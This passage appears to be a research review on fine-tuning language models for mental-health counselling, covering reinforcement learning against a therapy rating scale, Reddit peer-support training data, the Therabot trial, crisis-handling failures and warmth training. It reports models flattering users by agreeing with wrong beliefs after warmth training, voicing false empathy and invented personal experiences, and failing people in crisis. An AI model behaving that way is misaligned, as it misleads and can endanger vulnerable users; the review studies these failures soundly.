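The models that improved most had only been pretrained and weren't yet good at answering questions. Mistral Instruct, which was already an assistant, hardly changed, and training on the rewritten sessions lowered its score. Mixtral Instruct, also an assistant, improved from 5.55 to about 8. Still, most of the benefit in this experiment may have come from learning to answer in the expected format, which today's general-purpose models already do.

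The two judge models disagreed about which data was better. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred models trained on GPT-3.5's exchanges, and the researchers suspect it favours text that resembles other GPT models' output. Gemini more often preferred the models trained on the rewritten sessions. A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, none of them clinicians, also ranked the answers and usually placed those from models trained on the synthetic data highest. Neither the models nor the human judges compared the answers with a coach's actual words.

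### Rewarding therapy skills

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3, with 4 billion weights, as a CBT therapist, without giving it counsellors' replies to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model held four conversations with each simulated patient, each ten turns long, with five turns by each side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each conversation on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess therapists on skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework.

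The reward combined nine of the scale's 11 skills, leaving out two on which human raters had agreed poorly. It also penalised each of four safety failures: giving medical advice, or failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious trouble coping with daily life. Training then made the wording of the better conversations more likely and that of the worse ones less likely. The main run took 17,920 conversations and cost about $700.

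Two CBT practitioners, both co-authors, rated 20 conversations from each version without knowing which version they were reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. A clinician from outside the project saw a similar rise in skill in 20 conversations. When the researchers removed the safety penalty, Claude still rated the model's skills much higher but found a failure rate of 0.43, slightly worse than before any training. The model evidently doesn't learn to handle a crisis just by getting better at CBT.

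Huang and colleagues also tried other ways of changing the same model. Claude scored all 11 skills, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average skill |
|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 0.20 |
| Imitating real therapists' turns | 0.14 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by Claude | 0.31 |
| Automatic search for a better prompt | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |

A better prompt alone produced about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. But training on real therapists' words lowered the model's score for understanding the patient from 0.50 to 0.30.

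The two studies measured different things, which may explain why that result seems to contradict CARE. Astrin and colleagues asked whether replies resembled the counsellors', while Huang and colleagues asked whether a ten-turn chat displayed the skills of a full CBT session. A therapist's typical turn comes mid-session, is short and sets no agenda, so a model that copied such turns could sound more like a therapist and still score badly on the second measure. The paper doesn't report how the wording changed, so this explanation is untested, and the model may simply have imitated the therapists poorly.

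Human counsellors don't score very high on this scale either. Claude gave an average of 0.41 to the AnnoMI sessions that experts had labelled high quality, and 0.13 to the low-quality ones. Those counsellors were practising motivational interviewing, so they had no reason to assign CBT homework. The trained model's higher score shows that it follows the structure of CBT more closely than they did, not that it counsels better.

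### Exam knowledge is a separate matter

A model can correctly answer questions about what a counsellor should do without writing like a counsellor. In *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on CounselingBench, a set of questions based on an American licensing exam for clinical mental health counsellors. *MAGneT* (2025), which also used the test, describes it as 1,621 multiple-choice questions, each with details about a patient.

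Models fine-tuned on medical text were no more accurate than general-purpose ones. They justified their answers slightly better but made more mistakes about the patient's context. The leading models passed the minimum standard but fell short of experts. They did better on assessment and diagnosis than on core counselling attributes, such as empathy. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4o and even the smaller GPT-4o-mini exceeded the level required for a licence on questions from another American exam.

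These results fit the view that general pretraining already includes plenty of counselling theory, so fine-tuning would add little knowledge. They don't measure wording, because the models only had to choose and justify an answer. Medical text is also a poor substitute for counselling sessions, so the comparison isn't evidence against training on those sessions.

### What each kind of data passes on

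In *coTherapist*, Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) trained a model with only 1 billion weights in stages. It answers clinicians' questions instead of talking to clients. Further training on psychotherapy textbooks and lectures gave it accurate clinical terms and an academic tone. Training on therapists' turns from real sessions made it warmer and more personal, sometimes at the expense of detail. Training on exercises written by a larger language model made it organised and goal-directed, but terse and less warm, so the researchers combined the last two kinds of training. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they agree with the larger studies.

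Models fine-tuned on real sessions seem to learn the counsellors' style most directly, along with some of their sense of when to make each move. They also copy whatever the counsellors did badly, and Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that imitation may not produce a well-structured conversation. This training seems able to teach a model to give minimal responses, but not reliably, since one of Qi's two models trained on human counsellors gave them often and the other rarely.

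Training on experts' preferences can teach a model priorities, such as exploring before advising, but the model still chooses the words, so its replies may stay long and polished. In practice, the "expert" is often a language model applying principles that experts helped to write. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two therapists agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 and 170 of 200 pairs. This is reassuring, but the researchers had already removed the pairs with similar scores, where professionals would be most likely to disagree.

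Models fine-tuned on synthetic dialogues learn how those sessions unfold, which may differ from how real sessions do. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of human, partly human and synthetic conversations. In the synthetic ones, clients' distress often fell by a plausible amount, but it depended less on what the counsellor had just said. One model may write both sides, or both may follow the same plan, so the client can start to feel better because the session is nearly over. A language model labelled 24 per cent of the synthetic counsellors' turns as expressing empathy, compared with 13 per cent in chats between real people and trained peer supporters.

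Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on such dialogues may learn when clients usually recover without learning which replies help them, though they didn't train a model to test this. Their attempts to generate better dialogues made the timing of recovery more realistic, but turn-by-turn responsiveness remained weak. This seriously limits the usefulness of synthetic data, because a reflection is mostly a response to what the client has just said.

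### The missing comparison

Anyone deciding whether to fine-tune a model needs to know whether the result beats a leading general-purpose model with a careful prompt. Many studies don't make this comparison, or make it with an older model. *ODRA* (2026) omits the version of its model without fine-tuning, arguing that its very long replies would inflate the scores from GPT judges. *PSY-STEP* (2026) gives commercial models detailed prompts to act as CBT counsellors, but it uses older ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

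Newer general-purpose models have sometimes beaten specialised ones. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 out of 1 for its counselling replies and GPT-5.1 scored 0.92, while three specialised models scored between 0.68 and 0.72. One of the three, Meditron, is a medical model and so a weak candidate. The scores also use the same four criteria as the quality score in Qi's experiment, where human counsellors' minimal responses scored very low. Because these criteria penalise brevity, the scores can't show which model writes more like a counsellor.

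*PsychePass* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test. Twelve models, some general-purpose and some tuned for counselling, each held sessions of 40 to 50 turns with 100 simulated clients. The clients followed scripts that tested particular skills, for instance whether the model remembered an earlier conflict with a brother. A language model then compared the sessions in pairs, in a tournament. Its judgements agreed well with psychologists', but it assessed competence, not resemblance to a human counsellor. The researchers also used the tournament's judgements to train one model further, and the trained version beat the original 62 times for every 25 losses. Because that comparison is with the original model, it doesn't show whether such training works better than a careful prompt on a leading model.

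In TherapyGym, GPT-5 scored 0.76 for therapy skills with only two sentences of instructions, while the small specialised model scored 0.61 after reinforcement learning. GPT-5's score came from a separate test, in which the untrained small model also scored somewhat higher than elsewhere, so the true gap is probably narrower.

Comparisons between specialised and general-purpose models also mix the effects of fine-tuning and size, because the specialised models are usually much smaller. They can help someone choose between the finished systems, but they don't show what would happen if a developer fine-tuned the leading model.

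Qi's Japanese experiment comes closest to answering the question about language, but it covers only minimal responses. In it, GPT-5.4 matched a small model trained on counsellors' role-plays once it was given an instruction. No published study appears to have tested whole replies by having a carefully prompted 2026 model and a fine-tuned one continue the same unseen sessions, with counsellors judging the results blind. Privacy is one obstacle, as it was for Sahar, but role-played sessions like those in KokoroChat involve no real clients and would allow such a test.

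## Fine-tuning on peer-support conversations

Peer supporters answer each other in public, and researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of their replies from Reddit. This makes forum conversations an attractive substitute for private counselling sessions as training data. Their usefulness for teaching a model counsellors' language depends on how closely peers' replies resemble counsellors'.

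### What peers do differently

To compare the two groups, Welivita and Pu (2022), in *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, hired 12 trained counsellors through a freelancing website. The counsellors read 1,000 therapists' answers from Counsel Chat and 1,000 conversations from eight Reddit communities, including r/depression and r/offmychest. They gave each of the helpers' 17,261 sentences one of 15 labels, most of them from Moyers and colleagues' coding scheme for motivational interviewing. These are the shares of the sentences that received an agreed label:

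| Label | Therapists | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Advises without permission | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| Advises with permission | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Complex reflection | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Simple reflection | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Closed question | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Open question | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Gives orders | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Affirms | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Offers sympathy | 4.3% | 11.3% |
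| Emphasises the person's autonomy | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Confronts | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Warns | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Discloses something personal | 1.8% | 16.9% |
| Other, such as greetings | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Peers talked about themselves roughly nine times as often as the therapists did, and offered sympathy more than twice as often. The therapists gave far more information. When they talked about themselves, they tended to mention their work with clients, while peers described their own illnesses and friendships.

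Welivita and Pu conclude that therapists ask more questions and offer more reflections than peers, and they recommend adding both to peer data. But they compared raw counts, and the therapists wrote about a third more sentences. Questions and reflections made up a slightly larger share of what the peers wrote. A model trained on the peers' Reddit replies would probably learn to explain less, sympathise more and talk about itself, but its training data would contain almost the same proportion of reflections as the therapists' replies.

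The labels are also less certain than they appear in the table. The first two counsellors to read a sentence agreed on its label only 41 per cent of the time, and other counsellors then settled most of the disagreements by choosing between the two labels. Counsellors most often confused complex reflections with information. Small differences in the table may therefore not be real, but the gap in self-disclosure is too large to dismiss.

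The therapists' one-off answers are also a poor guide to counselling sessions, since they gave 77 per cent of their advice without permission, compared with 93 per cent among peers. Welivita and Pu suggest cleaning forum replies before training a model on them. They would remove confrontation and orders, and rewrite some closed questions as reflections. "Are you eating because you are bored?" could become a statement that begins "It seems that". They had not yet trained a model on replies cleaned this way.

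### Therabot's three sets of data

The makers of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, tried forum data first. Nicholas Jacobson and Michael Heinz began the project at Dartmouth College in 2019. Jacobson described its early failures in a podcast interview with John Moe, *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*.

The team had reason to expect good results from peer forums, because earlier research had linked access to them with better mental health among cancer survivors. But when someone told the first model that they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase from memory, that it felt depressed every day, had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

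The model probably learned this reply from peers, who often disclose their own experiences. When a person with depression writes "I feel like that every day", the reader finds support in knowing that someone else shares the experience and understands. The same sentence from a chatbot is false, and it gives a desperate user only more despair.

The team then built a new model from videos made for training psychotherapists. It answered the same question with "Mm-hm" or told the user to go on. After three to five exchanges, it would blame the user's problems on their relationship with their mother, even though nobody had mentioned her. "Mm-hm" sounds like something a therapist would say, and Qi found such minimal responses missing from synthetic counselling data, but it was the wrong reply to a direct question. The team judged about one in ten of the model's replies both acceptable and suited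 to the user.

For the third attempt, experts wrote the dialogues themselves, using treatments that had worked in randomised trials. One expert wrote what a patient might say and how the chatbot should answer, and another reviewed the dialogue before it entered the training data. More than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on this work. About six months before ChatGPT's launch, the team judged nine in ten of the chatbot's replies acceptable.

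The training data probably account for much of the improvement, since the three versions' failures and successes closely resembled the material they were trained on. But language models also improved a great deal between 2019 and 2022, and the team evaluated its own work. Jacobson's account doesn't include a test in which only the data changed.

The experts wrote their dialogues to show how a good chatbot should respond, which sometimes differs from what a counsellor would do. Jacobson says that users wouldn't accept a long series of questions with nothing in return, so Therabot offers help with a problem early on, whereas a psychologist might spend hours on assessment first. Therabot keeps other parts of a therapist's approach, such as asking questions that lead users to challenge their own beliefs.

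### A trial with no rival chatbot

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks, put the other 104 on a waiting list, and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the versions of Therabot in the trial used two open models, Falcon and Llama 2.

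Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, but its users also improved more than people on the waiting list. Jacobson describes the effects as similar in size to those of the best outpatient therapy. Participants used the app for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

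No group in the trial used a general-purpose chatbot. Jacobson told Moe that the team chose a waiting list as the comparison to measure the full effect of having Therabot, and that they had not compared it with other chatbots or directly with human therapists. Some of the benefit might come from daily prompts to use the app, or from talking to any fluent chatbot about one's problems. Staff also read every message in near real time, which most products could not offer. Jacobson told Hepburn that instructing a general-purpose model to act as a therapist is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies, but the trial did not test this.

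In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News (2026). Dartmouth reported in July that several more trials were finishing or about to start. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls the first trial's evidence foundational but says that claims of clinical benefit need larger trials, ideally against an active alternative.

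In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Both chatbot groups improved more than the no-intervention group on the main depression questionnaire, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The trial also can't show whether fine-tuning helps, because the therapy chatbot relied on prompts and a specialised design.

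### Peers' advice in GPT-4.1's words

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) again uses Reddit data, but with a different method. Its dataset, COPES, contains 4,455 posts from mental health communities. GPT-4.1 combined the comments on each post into a single reply for other models to imitate.

The researchers told GPT-4.1 to take every suggestion from a comment and to prioritise actionable ideas. Replies had to be casual, avoid "therapy speak" and usually stay under 300 words. They also had to hide the fact that they were summaries, and could present a commenter's experience with a phrase such as "I've found that". Because GPT-4.1 worded the peers' advice, a model trained on these replies learns GPT-4.1's imitation of how a peer writes.

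Chandra and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the summaries, then trained the models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For the DPO step, GPT-4.1 also wrote a worse reply to each post that was dismissive, moralising or otherwise unhelpful.

To score the results, a language model listed each recommendation in a reply. A recommendation counted as a match if it was close in meaning to one in the summaries for similar posts. If a reply suggested a journal, a walk, a therapist and a new job, and those summaries contained only the first two, it would score 0.5. These are the averages:

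| Model | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (general-purpose) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 (general-purpose) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi (medical) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Training the two general-purpose models to imitate the community's replies brought their advice much closer to the community's, but about half their recommendations still had no match. MediPhi scored almost as well before it was trained on any of the Reddit data, so peer conversations aren't the only source of such advice. DPO added almost nothing, perhaps because the models would rarely have written anything as bad as the rejected replies.

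Training also changed the kind of advice the models gave. Qwen and Gemma had mostly suggested seeing the situation differently or soothing oneself, for example by listening to music or going for a walk. Afterwards they gave less of this self-soothing advice, classed here as emotion-focused, and more problem-focused advice, meaning practical steps to change the situation. The change varied by subject. On trauma and abuse, all three models still gave emotion-focused advice most often, though Gemma gave it less often than before.

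The results don't show that peers prefer practical advice to comfort, because GPT-4.1 had instructions to favour actionable ideas and may have dropped much of the comfort in the comments. The scoring also ignored anything that wasn't a recommendation, such as "I went through this too", which Welivita and Pu's figures suggest is one of the most typical things a peer writes. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss personal stories and validation.

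A separate test of emotion and tone compared how often words from eight categories appeared in the models' replies and in the summaries. Gemma's word use moved closer to that of the summaries, but Qwen's and MediPhi's didn't change significantly. Since GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries, even a perfect score would not have shown that a model sounded like the people on Reddit.

### Training on votes and ratings

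Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, kept the peers' own words. They collected over 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in three stages:

1. The model imitated 42,503 comments that were among the highest-scoring replies to their posts.
2. It went through DPO on 4,390 pairs. Some paired a highly rated comment with a poorly rated one. Others paired a popular human comment with a reply that the model had written after the first stage, and treated the human comment as better.
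3. It went through DPO again on 675 pairs, based on ratings by people recruited online. They had rated community comments, replies by GPT-5-nano (a small commercial model) and replies by the model from the second stage.

Kim and colleagues then compared the wording of the replies and asked a new set of readers to rate the final version from 1 to 5. Formality is a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1:

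| Writer | Average words | Formality | Connection | Practical guidance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 215 | 0.53 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5-nano | 155 | 0.63 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 4.59 |
| LLUMI after votes | 239 | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| LLUMI after ratings | 331 | 0.98 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.49 |

Readers rated LLUMI far above the community whose comments and votes it was trained on. Its scores were close to GPT-5-nano's, and the two differed significantly on only one of five qualities, readability. But LLUMI's writing was much more formal than the community's. GPT-5-nano, which had no special training on r/SuicideWatch, was closer to the community in formality.

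The table doesn't show that training on votes made the model formal, because Kim and colleagues give no figures for Mistral before training or after the first stage. It may have been formal from the start. The second round of DPO made replies 92 words longer but left formality unchanged. The community's average comment length depends heavily on which comments are counted. Human comments averaged only 33 words in a separate test in the same paper, and LLUMI's replies would look ten times too long compared with those.

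The readers weren't necessarily members of r/SuicideWatch or in distress themselves, and the questions they answered favoured complete replies. A comment such as "I'm up late if you want to talk" would score low on practical guidance even if the person who wrote the post valued it more than any other comment.

### How preferences lead away from the people who express them

People often prefer text that they wouldn't write themselves. Someone with two minutes to spare may type three lines to a stranger and still rate a careful 300-word answer more highly. Imitation teaches a model to write as people do, but training on their preferences can lead it to produce text they like better than anything they wrote.

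A simplified calculation shows how far a weak preference can take it. Suppose the lengths of a model's replies follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, which makes the variance 2,500. Suppose also that each extra word raises a reply's score by 0.001, so that raters prefer a reply that is 100 words longer just 52.5 per cent of the time. Under the theoretical e^(score/β) rule for preference training, the average length becomes:

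new average = old average + (score per word × variance) / β

With β at 0.05, the value Kim and colleagues used, the new average is 200 + (0.001 × 2,500) / 0.05, or 250 words. The formula doesn't include the length of the raters' own comments, so the result would be the same even if those averaged 30 words. Real training only approximates this result, and LLUMI's second stage also included a term that rewarded imitating the better reply, which should have limited the increase in length.

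The choice of pairs can push a model away from a community more directly. In LLUMI's third stage, each post had three rated replies, one each from the community, GPT-5-nano and LLUMI. Two of the three possible pairs included the community's comment. Readers gave those comments the lowest average rating on every question, so they must usually have been the "worse" reply in their pairs, and the model would have learned from them mostly what to avoid.

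The second stage should have had the opposite effect, because it treated popular human comments as better than the model's own replies. But votes are ambiguous even when they come from community members. Kim and colleagues point out that an upvote may reflect a comment's visibility, its style or what feels good to bystanders, rather than what helps the person in distress. A model trained on votes therefore learns to write what bystanders like, which may not be what that person wants.

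### Peer, counsellor or favourite

Suppose the client who keeps putting off ringing her sister posts her message on a forum. A peer might answer, "I left it eight months with my brother. In the end I sent him a photo of our old dog and he rang that night." A counsellor might tell her that she misses her sister and that the call gets harder the longer she leaves it. Readers may rate both replies below a 300-word one that opens with sympathy, makes four suggestions and ends with encouragement.

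Self-disclosure is the clearest difference between peers and therapists in Welivita and Pu's figures, and Saha and colleagues found that Reddit members used first-person words far more often than GPT-4-Turbo did. A model meant to sound like a peer can learn to match that rate, but any story it told about its brother would be false, and more data won't solve that problem. COPES comes close to teaching models to make such false claims, because its summaries could use "I" for commenters' experiences.

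Unfiltered forum data is a poor choice for training a model to sound like a counsellor, as Therabot's first version showed. Peers reflect and ask questions, so some of their replies could be useful, but someone would have to select or rewrite them. Neither COPES nor LLUMI tested whether training brought a model's wording closer to counsellors', and an improvement on their measures doesn't imply that it did.

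LLUMI succeeded at the third aim, writing what readers prefer. Kim and colleagues also built a version that revises a peer's draft comment. Readers preferred the revision to the original in 82 per cent of 211 comparisons. They slightly disagreed that it kept the original writer's voice or style, rating it 2.67 out of 5 on average.

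## What fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning can bring a model's wording closer to a counsellor's, but someone at risk of suicide needs a reply that addresses the danger and leads to help. Few developers of counselling models have checked how their training affects such replies. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies published between 2020 and 2025, 18 of which used a fine-tuned or otherwise adapted model. Three studies briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically audited its model's safety with high-risk users. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from other kinds of study, including some of general-purpose models that were only prompted to counsel.

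### Counselling phrases without crisis skills

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, draw on the same 18-month project as *Therapy as an NLP Task*, but examine ethics instead of technique. They cover all 137 of its sessions with prompted models: the peer counsellors' 110 trials, which included versions of Llama and Claude as well as GPT, and the 27 replayed sessions. From what the peers and the three psychologists objected to, the researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, which they grouped under five themes:

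| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the person's context | Labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking" |
| Poor collaboration | Lecturing the client, or endorsing a harmful belief |
| Deceptive empathy | Writing "I hear you" or "I understand" |
| Unfair discrimination | Flagging accounts of abuse by women but not by men |
| Poor safety and crisis handling | Ending the conversation without giving a crisis contact |

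The crisis failures could be worded politely and sympathetically. One client wrote that they felt lonely and that it was too depressing. The model replied that it was sorry the client felt this way but couldn't provide the help needed, and recommended talking to a professional or someone trusted. A psychologist pointed out that the client had been describing rejection and abandonment, and that the model had responded with more of both. The psychologist thought it should have given a crisis line number and explained its limits with compassion. A good counsellor might use most of the same words, so a measure of vocabulary or tone would not detect the failure.

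The psychologists also objected to a reply that looks like a textbook reflection. A client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model answered that she had shared a significant pain, the feeling that her father might wish this and that she was a burden. All three psychologists thought this reinforced the belief. The model had instructions to follow CBT, in which the therapist would go on to question the belief, but it did not question it. The reply calls the belief a feeling, and a counsellor from another school might defend it as a first step.

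The charge of deceptive empathy is more contentious. The practitioners considered "I understand" deceptive from any chatbot, because a chatbot has no self that could understand. On that view, a model that copies counsellors' phrases more accurately becomes less ethical, even if clients find the phrases comforting. Fine-tuning on real sessions would make this worse, since counsellors say such things sincerely and often. A developer could avoid part of the problem by favouring reflections that make no claim about the speaker, such as "You miss her" rather than "I understand how much you miss her".

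Iftikhar and colleagues list kinds of violation but not how often each occurred, so we can't tell from their study whether a typical session was unsafe. They also made no human comparison of their own, and the peers in the original 27 sessions hadn't handled self-harm well either. The models are old, with Llama 3.2 and Claude 3 among the newest, and none was fine-tuned for counselling. The researchers ask others to find out whether fine-tuned models commit the same violations or subtler ones.

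### Steady empathy, changing safety

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim on GPT-4o and two later models. They wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and attachment to a chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an LLM judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

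| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance, but those in crisis detection and advice safety could not. Newer models recognised danger better, by more than the averages show. In one conversation with an acutely distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection averaged only 3.6 on the second and third turns, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Better detection later would not have helped a teenager who stopped writing after the third message, but it raised GPT-4o's average, because all the models scored well by the end of most conversations.

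The newer models were also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, advice safety fell from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. The professionals in *CounselBench* similarly flagged GPT-5 much more often than GPT-4 for giving clinical advice. A developer who tested only for empathetic language would have thought the three models equivalent and missed both changes.

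The first author's company built the judge, and nobody has yet compared its scores with clinicians'. The empathy scores are so close to the maximum that differences would be hard to detect. The empathy score covers attunement, validation and reflection, and users who called the newer models "cold" may have meant a change of tone that it doesn't capture. The advice score penalises overstepping a professional boundary, so some replies that lost marks may have contained sound advice. OpenAI's work with clinicians could explain the better crisis detection, but the models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any particular training.

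### Training models to be warmer

An experiment can isolate the effect of training by changing only the data used to train a model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT on a wide range of subjects and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o.

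They compared each warm model with its original on questions that have a correct answer. These are the average rises in the error rate:

| Type of question | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Across all four types, the average rise was 7.4 percentage points. These averages are a better guide to the typical effect than the rises of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary. Even so, the original models' error rates were between 4 and 35 per cent, so warmth training produced a relative increase in errors of about 60 per cent.

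Two features of ordinary counselling conversations widened the gap. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points above the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points above when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". An unhappy client might say that her antidepressants are useless and that she has read it's safe to stop them overnight. She needs sympathy and a correction, and these results suggest that a model trained for warmth is more likely to leave out the correction.

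Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result.

In the most informative check, GPT-4o rewrote the replies in the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the researchers trained three of the five models on this "cold" version. Error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this check for only two models; the published version adds GPT-4o. Instructing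 models to be warm, without any training, could also raise error rates, though the effects were smaller and less consistent. In the worst case, Qwen's error rate rose 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

This kind of warmth differs somewhat from a counsellor's, though. The researchers measured it by how much more probable a text becomes after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Friends often take sides, which counsellors try to avoid. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that replies from skilled therapists, who can disagree warmly, might make better training data, but they didn't test this.

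### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the conversations themselves. Fine-tuning on one kind of text can make a model worse at tasks that look different, such as single factual questions. Their experiment therefore included a version of the training data with no change of tone. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three small models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The first three tests below also appear, in somewhat different forms, in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and CounselBench's from 1 to 5:

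| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Trivia | Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Medical knowledge | Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
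| | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CounselBench | Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| | Qwen3 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Training on the original replies lowered every score in the table. It lowered scores on common falsehoods at least as much as training on the warm replies did. The full set of tests also covered reasoning, programming, honesty and refusing harmful requests. Excluding CounselBench, the warm version beat the original-reply version in 16 of 30 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in three. If warmth were the main cause of the damage, the warm version should have lost most of these comparisons.

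The CounselBench scores are the most relevant to counselling. GPT-4o rated the empathy of Qwen3's answers to mental health questions, and the score fell from 3.95 to 3.04 after training on ordinary chatbot conversations whose tone had not been changed. After training on warm replies, it was 4.00. But the warm models' high scores don't show that their answers were safe, because the scores measure empathy and the LLM judges in the original *CounselBench* study overlooked most of what professionals found toxic.

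### What each comparison isolates

Both research teams compared trained models with the originals, so their results combine the effect of the tone with the effect of training on those conversations in any tone. Shi and colleagues show that the effect of training, regardless of tone, can be large. Some of the damage after warmth training might therefore happen with any tone, and a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on neutral text is harmless.

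Their experiment doesn't overturn the comparison between warm and cold models. Those models were fine-tuned on the same conversations and differed only in how GPT-4o had rewritten the replies, so the gap between them must come from the rewriting. But part of the gap may come from a benefit of the cold style rather than harm from warmth, because being direct and concise could help a model answer factual questions. The cold 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the original, which fits this explanation.

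The studies conflict on one point, in that cold training left larger models about as accurate as before but training on the original replies made smaller models worse. Size is one possible reason, since the smallest Llama was the only warm model to lose general knowledge in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Another is that Shi and colleagues used far more conversations. Their original replies also came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so the training may have taught newer models to imitate an older, weaker one.

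Shi and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether warmth increases agreement with users. Before any training, their three models avoided sycophantic answers only 4 to 6 per cent of the time, so the test couldn't have detected much of an increase.

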